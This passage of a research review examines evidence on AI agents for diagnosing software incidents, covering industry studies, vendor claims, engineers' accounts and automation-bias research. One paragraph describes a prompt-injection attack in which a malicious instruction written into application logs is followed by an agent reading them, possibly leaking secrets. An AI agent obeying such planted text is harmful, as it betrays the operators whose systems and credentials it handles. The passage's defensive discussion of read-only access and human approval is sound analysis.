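AI tools can score well on real incidents when the search has already been narrowed. In *Log-Insight*, Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that Huawei uses to diagnose incidents from logs. Ordinary programs group the log lines and look for values that are much more common in errors than in successes, such as one version of an app. A language model then turns the short list of values into ranked explanations. In ten runs on each of 11 past incidents, the system ranked the right cause among its top three explanations more than 90%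 of the time, and took 27 seconds on average.

Each of those incidents came with the log stream of one particular service, so the system didn't have to find out which service to look at. Giving three explanations instead of one also raised its chances of being right. Some of the incidents were easy, too. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the right cause always came first, a model that saw only a random sample of log lines scored 0.80 in one incident, close to the full system's 0.88. In two others, the model with the random sample scored 0.30 and 0.25, against 0.71 and 0.95 for the full system, so the preparation does help when the clue is rare.

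Benchmark scores aren't always higher than scores from live use. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the best model solved only about 11% of failures. A score of 11% or 87% is little help in predicting how a model will do on a company's own outages unless the company's systems and definition of a right answer resemble the benchmark's.

### Local knowledge and simple harnesses

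The gains at Meta came mostly from teams that had written down their own procedures. In RCAtlas, simple harnesses that leave the reasoning to the model beat agents that follow their designers' steps. These results probably don't conflict, because the Meta result is about what an agent knows and the RCAtlas result is about who decides its next step.

Diviner's workflow is a starting plan, and the lead agent may drop or reorder its steps during the investigation. The weaker agents in RCAtlas had to follow their workflows, whose steps were general, such as following the chain of calls downwards. A strong model can work out such steps for itself, but it can't work out that payment slows down every week during the finance team's report. Notes and tools from earlier diagnoses of a system similarly helped general agents in a test by Huang and colleagues.

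The procedure also has to fit the failure. According to *Beyond Microservices*, the agent FoA scored 64% in its original test, compared with about 35% for a plain agent. It did worse than the simple harnesses in RCAtlas, where it mostly had to use its generic procedure.

Ghosh and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They replayed past incidents with the same Claude model, once as a plain agent and once inside Diviner. The average score for identifying the exact cause rose from about 19% with the plain agent to 30% with Diviner, a gain of 11 points (interval 3 to 20). Diviner also ran in 52% less time, which is unrelated to the 52% cut in time to mitigation. Scores for pointing in a useful direction and sticking to the evidence barely changed.

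But the plain agent lacked everything that Diviner adds, including the skills, past incidents, special tools and team of workers. Nobody tested a plain agent with the same written knowledge. If that agent did equally well, Meta could keep the notes and drop much of the rest. A small study at Westermo, a maker of network equipment, offers some support for a simpler design. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) used AI to diagnose failed overnight tests and found that a single agent wrote its reports faster and more cheaply than an orchestrated group of agents. They tried only two failures, and a group may do better on harder ones.

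Teams that adapt a tool to their work may also use it more. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent over a year building an assistant with the analysts of a security operations center, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they were trusting its answers.

### Meta's DrP helped without a language model

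Another system at Meta automates parts of alert investigations using written procedures alone. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which engineers turn their runbooks into programs called analyzers. When an alert fires, the right analyzer runs the queries, compares regions and versions, and puts its findings on the alert page. More than 300 teams use over 2,000 analyzers, which run about 50,000 times a day.

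DrP's analyzers follow rules written by engineers, along with statistics and machine-learning models that rank recent changes as likely causes. The researchers planned to add language models but had not done so when they described the system. The 20% lower average time to resolution they report is therefore evidence for automated runbooks, not for AI assistants.

As with Diviner, the comparison is weakened because teams chose whether to use DrP. It covers more than a year of incidents, but only those that went through a formal review. Teams with fewer than five analyzers improved by 10% to 15%. The researchers report improvements of 50% to 80% for teams with at least ten, but results vary more among the eight such teams they list. One team's time fell from 772 hours to 139, while another's, with 12 analyzers, fell only from 287 to 267, or 7%. A third team's time fell from 44.3 hours to 28.4,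 which is an improvement of 36%, not the published 56%.

Before-and-after figures for single teams also tend to overstate a tool's effect. A team is most likely to adopt a tool after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better even without it. Resolution times of several hundred hours must include much more than finding the cause.

DrP's pattern closely resembles Diviner's: teams that had written down few of their procedures gained little, while teams that had written down many gained a lot. Part of the 52% may therefore come from the procedures themselves. DrP's developers originally aimed to automate investigations completely but gave that up, partly because analyzers went out of date and some engineers preferred to keep control.

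### Amazon's runbook assistant

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested a language-model agent for 17 weeks with a team of eight engineers who run a data-reporting service at Amazon Web Services. The agent read each new ticket, searched the runbook and the logs, and posted a likely cause and next steps, typically after 36 seconds. During the nine-week second phase, it also compared what the engineers had done with the runbook and suggested edits to it.

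The study covered 232 tickets, 203 of them from automatic alarms. D'Antonio and Xie report a positive downward trend in resolution time, but their weekly figures support that only for the first phase. Dividing the total days that alarm tickets stayed open by their number gives these averages:

| Period | Alarm tickets | Average days open |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, weeks 1 to 4 | 25 | 8.1 |
| First phase, weeks 5 to 8 | 43 | 1.9 |
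| Second phase, weeks 1 to 4 | 58 | 3.7 |
| Second phase, weeks 5 to 9 | 77 | 5.4 |

The time alarm tickets stayed open fell and then rose again. It averaged 4.7 days over the whole second phase, up from 4.2 days in the first. The weekly average jumped from 0.95 days in the sixth week of the second phase to 8.8 days in the seventh. With so few tickets a week, a handful of slow ones can move the average that much.

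The agent was active from the first week and no other team worked without it, so there is no earlier period or separate group to compare with. One incident could also lead to several tickets. The fall in the first phase may be due to the agent, easier tickets or the closing of a few old problems.

When tickets stay open for days, their resolution time is also a poor test of an agent that answers in seconds, because most of that time is probably spent waiting for someone to start the repair. D'Antonio and Xie write that they would have liked to measure the time to diagnosis, but their ticket system didn't record it.

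The agent's suggestions didn't clearly lead to more runbook edits either. The team made 28 changes for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 changes for 155 tickets in the second, when the agent was proposing edits. The weeks with the most tickets tended to have the fewest changes per ticket, so engineers may have lacked time to make them. The agent was also little help when the runbook did not cover a failure. In one incident caused by a faulty internal library, the agent fetched a loosely related page, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition.

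### The Security Copilot studies

The only randomized trial here that resembles operations work tested Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security and IT teams. Bono and Xu (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, 2024) recruited 182 freelancers, gave half of them the assistant and analysed the results of the 181 who completed the tasks satisfactorily. Everyone worked in Microsoft's real administration programs, filled with simulated data for a small organisation. Their tasks included finding out why users couldn't sign in and which policy was causing trouble on a device. The best performers earned more.

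| Type of question | Change in accuracy with Copilot | Change in time with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +12%, could be chance | +25% |
| Choose all that apply | +22% | −24% |
| Written answer | +146% | −61% |
| All questions | +35% | −30% |

The researchers adjusted the times for accuracy. Because the people with Copilot were more accurate, they estimated how long the others would have needed to reach the same accuracy and compared that with the Copilot group's time. This assumes that, with more time, the others would have gained correct answers at a steady rate.

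Copilot helped most when people had to gather facts from many records and least when they only had to pick an answer. On multiple-choice questions, people spent more time waiting for its replies than it saved them, though much of the loss came from the first question, when they were still learning to use it. Copilot saved about 18 minutes on average, but 42% of its users thought it had saved them more than 30. Unlike METR's developers, these users were right that the tool saved time.

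An outage also requires someone to pull facts together from many places, so some of this benefit should carry over. But the trial lacked much of what makes an outage hard. The data didn't change while people worked, every question had a known answer, and a wrong answer did no damage. About half of the participants had less than a year's experience in managing devices, and none of them knew the organisation, which was fictional. An on-call engineer who knows her own services has less to gain from AI than they did.

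*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) is a related study of real work on security incidents. It compares 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, across 95,522 incidents. After subtracting the change in resolution times among non-adopters, adopters' times were 3% longer in the first month after adoption, 13% shorter in the second and 30% shorter from the third month on. Only the last result is distinguishable from zero, and only barely, since its standard error implies an interval from less than 1% to 51%.

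The researchers acknowledge the selection effect. An organisation may buy Copilot because its security team has just received a bigger budget, which also pays for more analysts. Organisations that expect the greatest benefit are also the most likely to buy it. Most of the alternative calculations gave savings of about 30% but narrowly missed statistical significance.

A security incident in this study is a bundle of alerts about suspicious activity. Usually nothing has stopped working, and an analyst may close the incident as harmless after reading the evidence. The study measures time from when the analyst opens the incident and leaves out any that took more than 12 hours. The 30% reduction therefore applies to reading and judging evidence, which in an outage means triage and diagnosis. If the shop's 40 minutes of diagnosis fell by 30%, its 80-minute outage would be 12 minutes shorter, or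 15%.

A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), found that adopters took 54% less time to resolve conflicting device policies and were 68% less likely to reopen a security incident. The second figure drops to 19%, which could be due to chance, when the calculation includes organisations with unusually high reopening rates. Microsoft staff carried out all three studies of Microsoft's product.

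### Where the vendors' figures come from

Companies that sell AI for outages advertise much larger or more certain time savings. Three widely quoted figures are 25%, 40% and "up to 95%", and none comes from a fair comparison.

The monitoring company New Relic states in its *2026 AI Impact Report* that customer accounts using its AI resolved issues about 25% faster during 2025. The gap was wider in May, when AI accounts took 27 minutes and the others took 50. New Relic compared the AI accounts with all accounts that did not use the AI features, without matching them by size or type. The AI accounts released new software up to 453 times a day, compared with 87 times for the others. New Relic presents the faster resolution as a benefit of AI, but companies that release five times as often probably had better tools and larger teams to begin with.

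The 25% also measures how long an "issue", a group of related alerts, stays open, not how long an outage lasts. New Relic's AI does the grouping, so a failure that sets off ten alerts may count as ten issues in one account and one in another. The "AI" includes older features that use fixed rules and statistics. New Relic acknowledges that many other factors affect these results.

Rootly's *AI-Assisted Debugging* (2026) promises in its headline to cut production fix time by 40%, but the text says only that teams can cut resolution time by "up to 40%". Although Rootly sells incident-management software, the article contains no data from its customers. Its evidence is a LinkedIn post about one person's debugging and a company's web page about coding assistants, which report that developers fix bugs 40% to 50% faster with AI. Neither source covers outages, which are often resolved by something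 other than a code fix.

Shan and Ratchford, in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, write that Datadog's agent, Bits AI SRE, helps teams cut time to resolution by up to 95%. They give no baseline resolution time, number of incidents or comparison group. Datadog's product page, *Bits Investigation*, advertises restoring services 90% faster. The launch announcement, as carried in Help Net Security's *Datadog introduces Bits AI SRE to automate alert investigation*, mentions tests in more than 2,000 customer environments and quotes a customer whose resolution times "improved significantly", but gives no figure for that improvement.

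Grafana Labs' *Leading digital banking platform* also uses "up to", reporting that one customer's resolution time fell "in some instances by up to ~60%". Such a figure describes the best case, which can look impressive even if a tool does nothing, because incidents vary enormously in length. With the spread assumed for the randomized test, if someone picks two incidents at random as "before" and "after", the second will be at least 95% shorter than the first about 8% of the time. A vendor with 2,000 customers could find well over a hundred such pairs by chance.

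## What do on-call engineers say helps, and what wastes their time?

On-call engineers who use AI agents say the agents save them time gathering evidence but waste their time when they misread it. An agent searches logs, writes queries and lists recent changes faster than a person, but it may then settle on a wrong cause that fits the facts. Many of these engineers work for companies that sell such agents, and hardly any of them counted the wrong answers.

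Alex Palcuie helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, which makes and sells it, and previously worked on the reliability of Google's cloud. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, his March 2026 talk at QCon London, a conference for senior software engineers, he answered no and pointed out that his team is still hiring. Since January he has turned to Claude during incidents before opening his dashboards, but he said the dashboard would sometimes have been the better choice (QCon London, 2026).

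### Reading logs and writing queries

Palcuie thinks Claude is better than any person at this stage. It writes queries with almost no mistakes, runs many of them at once and reads thousands of log lines without tiring.

His best example comes from New Year's Eve 2025, when few staff were at work and requests to the model Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail. He asked Claude Code to look into the errors.

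1. It queried the last hour of errors and found a crash in the code that processes images.
2. It found the place in the company's code that raised the error. That code had been live for weeks without anyone triggering the fault.
3. It read several failing requests and found that the fault occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images.
4. It checked who was sending them, and found about 200 accounts that had all started that night.
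5. It looked at when those accounts were created, and found about 4,000 from the same period with the same email pattern. The other 3,800 had never sent a request.
6. It concluded that the real problem was fraud, and that the errors were a side effect.

Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and stopped there, without calling in the account-abuse team on a holiday. Each query was simple, and the agent's advantage was that it kept investigating after it had explained the errors. It also had a file Palcuie had written on how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a second file on where the company keeps its data.

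In Palcuie's second example, servers written in the programming language Rust were crashing. A colleague who had joined two or three months earlier and had no on-call training pointed Claude Code at the logs. The tool identified the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

Palcuie recommends two ways to start. The first is to give the agent the query behind the alert and ask it to split the result by region, cloud provider and error type, and to compare it with the previous week. An engineer who needs five or ten minutes to reach a computer then has a first analysis ready on arrival. The second is to give the agent one failed request and have it trace the request through every system, each of which keeps its logs in a different format. He still re-checks some of what the agent reports.

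Agents also waste time at this stage. Vladyslav Budichenko, whose company Vocaly AI sells voice agents rather than incident tools, spoke about using agents on call at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers. His slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, describe agents that dig too deep into unimportant alerts, widen the investigation until it has no focus, or get stuck analysing noise. A single agent that receives too much data becomes generic and can't prioritise. The abstract, *AI Agents for Incident Investigation* (Budichenko, 2026), also lists cases of bad advice among the topics to be covered, but the slides don't show how often each type of failure occurred.

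A two-person team at STCLab, which sells software for managing heavy website traffic, found that its AI agent wasted searches when it had no instructions about where to look for logs. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published the team's account of running HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that it also hosts. Some parts of STCLab's system store logs and traces centrally and others don't. The agent queried logs where nobody was collecting any, used up its steps and asked for more information. After the team listed which tools not to use in each part of the system, wasted queries fell from 16 to two per investigation.

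Reading the agent's answer takes time too. *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026) collects answers from John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs. Long finds that judging an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. She knows which colleagues are usually right, so she can tell how much checking a remark needs. Salter works for Uptime Labs, which sells incident-response training.

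### Finding what changed

Anthropic releases services, settings and scheduled jobs all the time, so Palcuie's team built a curated list of the big changes across the company. Claude receives the time of the incident, picks out the changes around it and reads the code to see which could matter. Palcuie has to keep it from announcing that it has found the root cause, because it has usually found three possible causes. If one of them is a release that is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall.

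Another Anthropic engineer, Sachin Malhotra, uses an agent on the systems that build and test the company's code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which promotes the product the agent runs on, he describes getting a message at 10pm that about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. The agent found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of software on or off without a new release. The agent judged the change safe to reverse, a colleague reversed it, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. This is about as easy as diagnosis gets, because the cause was a single change, made the same day, with a direct effect. A wrong guess would also have done less harm than in a customer outage, because these failures mainly delay Anthropic's own engineers.

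Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software and an investigating agent, describes a harder case in *A tale of two incident responses* (2026). The engineers responded to alerts about a slow service by undoing releases, checking database logs and restarting machines. In the background, the agent compared query volumes and delays with recent releases and identified a new page for analysing usage as the cause. A database query behind that page joined tables without a limit and used up the available connections. The agent reached this answer 20 minutes before the engineers, who had spent most of their time working out whether their own release was responsible.

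The post's author had used AI to write the faulty query, which passed the tests and a thorough review. Grafana Labs doesn't report whether anyone acted on the agent's answer before the engineers reached the same conclusion, so the 20 minutes are only a possible saving. The company also chose this incident after knowing how it ended.

### Proposing a cause

Palcuie's main complaint is about KV cache failures, which Anthropic sees often. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Servers store intermediate results in the KV cache to avoid repeating the calculation. If the cache fails, they have to process whole prompts again. For a prompt with 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, losing the cache means ten times as much work, although the customer has sent nothing extra.

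On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests to process prompts roughly doubles just as the errors appear. Every time he has asked Claude about such a graph, it has concluded that demand rose and that Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. The cause is a broken cache, and the useful response is to find out what broke it and whether any of the cache can be saved. A new colleague who trusted Claude's answer would look for spare servers instead.

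He could add this case to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in the next 99 situations. So he doesn't trust language models to handle incidents on their own. Counting the customers who send requests might settle this case, because that number would rise in a real surge but stay about the same if the cache had failed.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, an Amazon Web Services coding tool, uses Kiro on its own alerts. One alarm looked like a shortage of capacity for a whole model, but the agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. That pointed to uneven limits on the groups, and eventually to a bug in software that Kiro depends on.

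Somarouthu's main example is an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's replies were stalling halfway. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis that ruled out all but two explanations, a bug in production and a problem with scaling capacity. The on-call engineer still had to decide whether to fix the bug or escalate to another team, but narrowing the search that far helps a lot at that hour.

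Missing information can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. At Mercedes-Benz.io, a carmaker-owned software company that doesn't sell incident tools, an agent investigated the wrong service. Aires (2026), in *Shift-AI*, explains that the fault was in a newly added service that the first one depended on. The agent had no information about the new dependency, so it wrote a plausible report about the part of the system covered by its information. The same team's best example of the agent helping is a service that kept crashing and restarting, where the agent matched the restarts to the application's logs faster than a person switching between browser tabs.

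Sharing a wrong lead with everyone does more harm than keeping it private. *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment*, an engineer's post, describes an early experiment in which an AI tool put an unverified explanation into a live incident channel, and the person leading the response lost time investigating it. Long argues more generally that bad AI predictions reduce people's performance much more than good ones improve it.

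### What the reported times leave out

| Account | Time by hand | Time with the agent | Wrong answers counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs | 28 minutes to the cause | 8 minutes | No, a single incident |
| Anthropic, build failures | About an hour to investigate and fix | 14 minutes to the first analysis (median) | No, but Malhotra admits it is sometimes wrong at first |
| Somarouthu, Kiro | No figure | 13.6 minutes in one incident | No, only "hundreds of corrections" in thousands of runs |
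| CNCF, STCLab | 15 to 20 minutes of triage per alert | Under 2 minutes to read the summary | No |
| *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment* | 30 to 90 minutes of gathering evidence | 3 minutes | Yes, none in three past incidents |

The times for debugging by hand are mostly the engineers' own estimates, and METR's trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be. The times with the agent end when it answers or when someone has read the answer, so they leave out the time spent checking it.

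STCLab's time savings depend on the missing error rate. Its system groups about 40 alerts a day into 12 investigations. If an engineer would otherwise spend 15 to 20 minutes on each and now spends two minutes reading a summary, the team saves 2.6 to 3.6 hours a day. If a quarter of the summaries are wrong and someone repeats those three investigations by hand, the team saves 1.9 to 2.6 hours. This estimate assumes that the engineers notice every wrong summary. The saving is still large for two people, and the agent costs about four cents per investigation.

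The engineer who replayed three past incidents also points out that one went unnoticed for ten hours, and argues that the tool would have found the cause in three minutes. But somebody has to start the tool, and nobody had a reason to while the failure was unnoticed.

### Choosing a fix

All these engineers leave the risky decisions to people. Long wants agents to have read-only access during incidents, because any access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. The Mercedes-Benz.io team separates diagnosis, mitigation and final repair, and a person decides when to move from one to the next. So far, the team has used agents only for diagnosis. Aires suggests that the need for approval should depend on how much an action affects and whether someone can undo it.

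The Kiro agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. At that rate, an investigation with 200 calls would include about six that write something. Diagnosis therefore consists almost entirely of looking things up, so a company can withhold most other permissions without losing much. The 96.9% figure doesn't measure how often the diagnosis is right.

An agent with read-only access can still leak passwords if it can read secrets and send messages. Budichenko describes an attack in which someone makes an application write a malicious instruction into its own logs. An agent that reads those logs during an incident may follow the instruction.

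LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, lets AI agents write the repair. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes three of these agents. The first investigates an alert and writes a plan, the second re-checks the evidence and can rewrite or reject the plan, and the third makes the change and opens a pull request for the on-call engineer to review. Salem reports that the second agent catches overconfident plans, but gives no figures.

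Most of Salem's effort went into connecting the agents. In the first version, an emoji on a chat message was supposed to trigger the next agent, but this often failed, and work stopped without leaving a record. A repeated alert could also produce five nearly identical pull requests for an engineer to read. The team now passes work along through tickets and gives each failure a fixed identifier, so the agents can recognise one they have already handled.

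### Writing the review and the handover

Palcuie used to hate writing postmortems. He now gives Claude the incident's chat messages, the call transcript and a template, and gets back a readable draft that is about 80% complete.

The drafts are weak on causes. Claude tends to name only one, such as a release, when an outage usually has several. Claude also doesn't know the history, for example why nobody ever tested the backup database. At the online shop, Claude's draft would name the 13:30 release of payment as the cause. In a good review, engineers would also ask why no test caught the growing memory use and why the first alert came from checkout.

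People may believe AI drafts because they read well. Palcuie has seen unreviewed drafts spread through the company and asks engineers not to share them. His team tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a person wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as official until people have dealt with every todo. This catches only the gaps that Claude flags. Allspaw raises a similar problem with AI-written timelines, asking how the AI decides which events to leave out.

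Palcuie says shift handovers are probably the most uncomplicated win, because Claude only has to summarise. The next engineer reads one paragraph with links instead of 200 to 400 messages. This works only if the person on call writes down each step in a shared channel. Malhotra's team also uses its agent for daily and weekly summaries. The team had to revise the format of its status reports several times before people found them readable.

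### Working practices that several teams share

**Engineers value evidence they can check.** When Log-Insight was new, engineers were reluctant to act on its summaries during outages. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that the engineers came to accept the system mainly because they could check its statistics. A report might show that one server address appeared in 15.3% of the error lines and in none of the successful ones. Engineers looked at these figures even when they trusted the conclusion, because the figures gave them ideas about what to examine next. The Kiro agent links every claim to the query behind it. The tool in *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment* can propose a cause only if at least one independent data source supports it. Otherwise it reports "insufficient evidence" and lists what to check next.

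A confidence score helps an engineer only if it matches how often the tool is right. Grafana's agent gave its correct answer a confidence of 0.91, but Grafana Labs gives no figures on whether answers with such scores are right about nine times in ten.

**It helps to replay old incidents first.** The engineer with the three-minute tool tested it on a slow chain of timeouts, a bad release and a failure at an outside provider. It got all three right, and in the last case correctly ruled out the company's own releases. But a tool that is right half the time would pass a three-incident test one time in eight. With 30 incidents, a tool that is right 85% of the time will usually get between 22 and 29 right, while one that is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least 22. The test also has to hide everything written after the cause became known, or the tool can look up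 the answer.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google tests agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. An agent gets no credit for a final action such as "a rollback" unless it names the exact program and version. When an incident ends, the system proposes a record of what fixed it, and the on-call engineer accepts or corrects the record. This gives Google new test cases with little extra work.

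A team without a collection of old incidents can compare the agent with its engineers on new ones. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) suggests giving an agent read access and, for two weeks, having it report on the noisiest alert before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent had missed. Tane, who is building an AI product for running services, expects this to be rare. Noisy alerts are mostly false alarms, though, so an agent could do well in this test and still be poor at diagnosing real outages.

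**Writing down what the team knows can help.** At STCLab, the same model scored 4.6 out of 5 on an alert with a runbook and 3.6 without one. With the runbook, it recognised a known error within four steps and spent the rest checking it, whereas without one it pursued three unrelated explanations over more than 20 steps. This was a single alert that the runbook covered, so the gain will be smaller for new kinds of failure.

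The Kiro team has written 107 playbooks. The agent first reads only an index of them, then opens the one that matches the alert, because loading them all would fill its context. Malhotra worked through one incident with Claude step by step, then had it write down the procedure, which came to 617 lines for a single class of bug. His agent also adds the lessons of each incident to a log that it reads before the next investigation.

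Teams need to keep these notes up to date. The missing connection at Mercedes-Benz.io was a gap in the team's notes, and Aires recommends updating them after incidents. Automatic learning can also go wrong, and Somarouthu reports that the system for storing lessons once accepted whatever text happened to be pending.

### Have the complaints changed since the summer of 2026?

Engineers complain less about agents that can't do the basic work. In April, STCLab reported that a small model it ran itself couldn't produce valid commands and that most of the larger ones it rented didn't work with its agent either. Budichenko's slides in March quoted 11% accuracy from a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. By contrast, Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, given raw telemetry during the company's own incidents, forms an explanation and checks it. Grafana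 Labs, which sells a product for organising data, now sees a lack of well-organised data as the main limit. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) similarly advises teams to give their ordinary coding agent context before shopping for a specialised product.

AI agents still confuse correlation with causation. In October, seven months after Palcuie's talk, Rachleff and colleagues at Cognition listed this among the errors they built a second agent to catch. The second agent challenges the first one's reasoning during the investigation, for example when the first agent treats a recent release as a proven cause. They report that earlier agents also searched too narrowly and attempted large code changes when a rollback would have been enough, but they consider those limits largely overcome. One of their customers says that its engineers mostly don't get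 paged any more.

Some engineers now disagree about handing the pager to an AI agent. In November, Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said on the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would do so, although he wouldn't have six months earlier. The agent would investigate, open a pull request with a fix, and only then wake a person to review it. The host, Darin Pope, didn't think he could do that.

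Opinions may have improved partly because different people are giving them. Dhandala, Tane and Cognition all sell such tools, while Long and Allspaw, who were still cautious in August, don't. Pope worries more about the repair than the search. An agent that finds an unexpected null may just add a check for it, which stops the crash but leaves the cause in place, as it would have in the shop's shipping service.

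## What does relying on an assistant do to engineers?

An assistant can leave engineers worse off in two ways. A wrong suggestion can pull them away from an answer they would have found alone, and a long run of correct suggestions can leave them out of practice when the assistant fails. The clearest evidence of the first effect comes from a study of nurses, and of the second from a small trial in which developers learned less with AI, especially about debugging. Neither study involved an outage.

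### Where the claim about bad predictions comes from

Beth Adele Long said at Incident Fest 2026, an event about incident response, that bad AI predictions harm performance more than good ones help it. According to Salter, she credited J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime. Reed took the figures in his earlier talk, *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, from an experiment with nurses by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University.

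*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the set-up, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

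The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A drop of more than 100% means that nurses rated patients who were fine as more worrying, on average, than emergency patients. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it to −0.6.

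Misleading predictions harmed participants' performance even on cases they found easy without AI. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the estimate, shown as a solid red bar, influenced participants more than the notes did, even when the notes didn't support it. Notes alone helped and harmed performance in the same pattern, but less strongly. Participants did not reliably notice when the AI was wrong.

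These figures compare the AI at its best with the AI at its worst, so they don't give a fixed ratio for weighing good advice against bad. At the midpoint of each range, a tool that was always at one extreme or the other would have to be right 64% of the time (108/168) to leave people no worse off. A slightly wrong prediction would presumably do less harm than a very wrong one.

Most participants were also undergraduates, who may be easier to sway. In medical imaging, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study in which the most junior readers gained most from AI and another in which inexperienced readers were most susceptible to its errors. But Morey and his colleagues write that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake.

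### Does the result apply to debugging?

Unlike the nurses, an engineer can test the assistant's suggestion. If it suggests that a release caused the errors, she can undo the release and watch the error rate. But the test takes time, and she has to be willing to believe a result that contradicts the assistant. The nurses could still be misled with contrary evidence on their screens.

The closest software experiments are older and concern automatically generated patches. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes a trial by Tao and colleagues in which developers received either one generated patch, of high or low quality, or just the name of the faulty method. The high-quality patches increased the number of correct repairs, although they fully fixed only three of the five bugs.

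In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), developers used a tool that helped them filter out wrong patches. They did much better when the set contained good patches and not significantly worse when every patch was poor, the opposite of the nurses' pattern. A wrong patch could still hint at where the fault was. However, the paper warns that many poor patches can affect performance, and a small study can easily miss a moderate loss.

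Experiments with language models are less reassuring. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, programmers without AI solved more tasks. The researchers also worried about the time spent on unsolved tasks, because some programmers using AI spent far too long going in a useless direction. Reed describes responders who used AI to translate code into a language they barely knew and caused a second incident. He thinks this made the outage two to three times as long, but says he can't prove it.

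The break-even rule for asking an assistant leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that an engineer searches as fast after a wrong answer as she would have without one. Suppose instead that the wrong answer affects how she reads the evidence and doubles the time her own search takes. For the shop's 40-minute diagnosis, with five minutes for prompting and checking and ten lost to a wrong lead, the assistant then has to be right 61% of the time to save any time, up from 30%. The doubling is a guess, but it would matter for an agent like Meta's Diviner, which gave a useful direction in 60% of incidents.

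Reed advises engineers to use AI to gather data and direct their attention, and to be wary of its conclusions. The nurses' results support this as a way to limit harm, but it also gives up part of the benefit, since the notes helped less than an accurate estimate did. Hiding an agent's conclusion therefore makes more sense when the agent is right half the time than when it is nearly always right.

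### Bainbridge's argument

Even when an assistant's answers are right, relying on them can gradually weaken engineers' skills. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes the same problem in largely automated factories and aircraft. Designers leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, along with the duty to step in when the automation fails. Something unusual is usually wrong by then, so operators need more skill than before, but the automation has taken away the routine work that gave them that skill.

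Bainbridge separated several things that operators lose:

- **Skill at the controls.** A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't tell whether the plant or her own correction is at fault.
- **Knowledge of how the system behaves.** People recall what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone doesn't stick.
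- **A picture of the present state.** Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that picture.

On-call engineers risk the same losses. Suppose an agent at the shop restarts the payment service twice, adds servers, and wakes the engineer after 20 minutes. She then has to find the fault and work out which changes on the graphs the agent caused.

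Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. An agent that restarted the payment service whenever its memory filled up would keep errors low for weeks, and nobody would look for the leak. On a busy holiday, the memory might fill faster than the restarts could clear it, and engineers would have to diagnose the leak for the first time under heavy traffic.

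She was also concerned that, while the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, their successors would not have that experience. Elizabeth (2026) applies this to junior engineers in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, published in a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, and borrows the term "never-skilling" for people who never build the skill.

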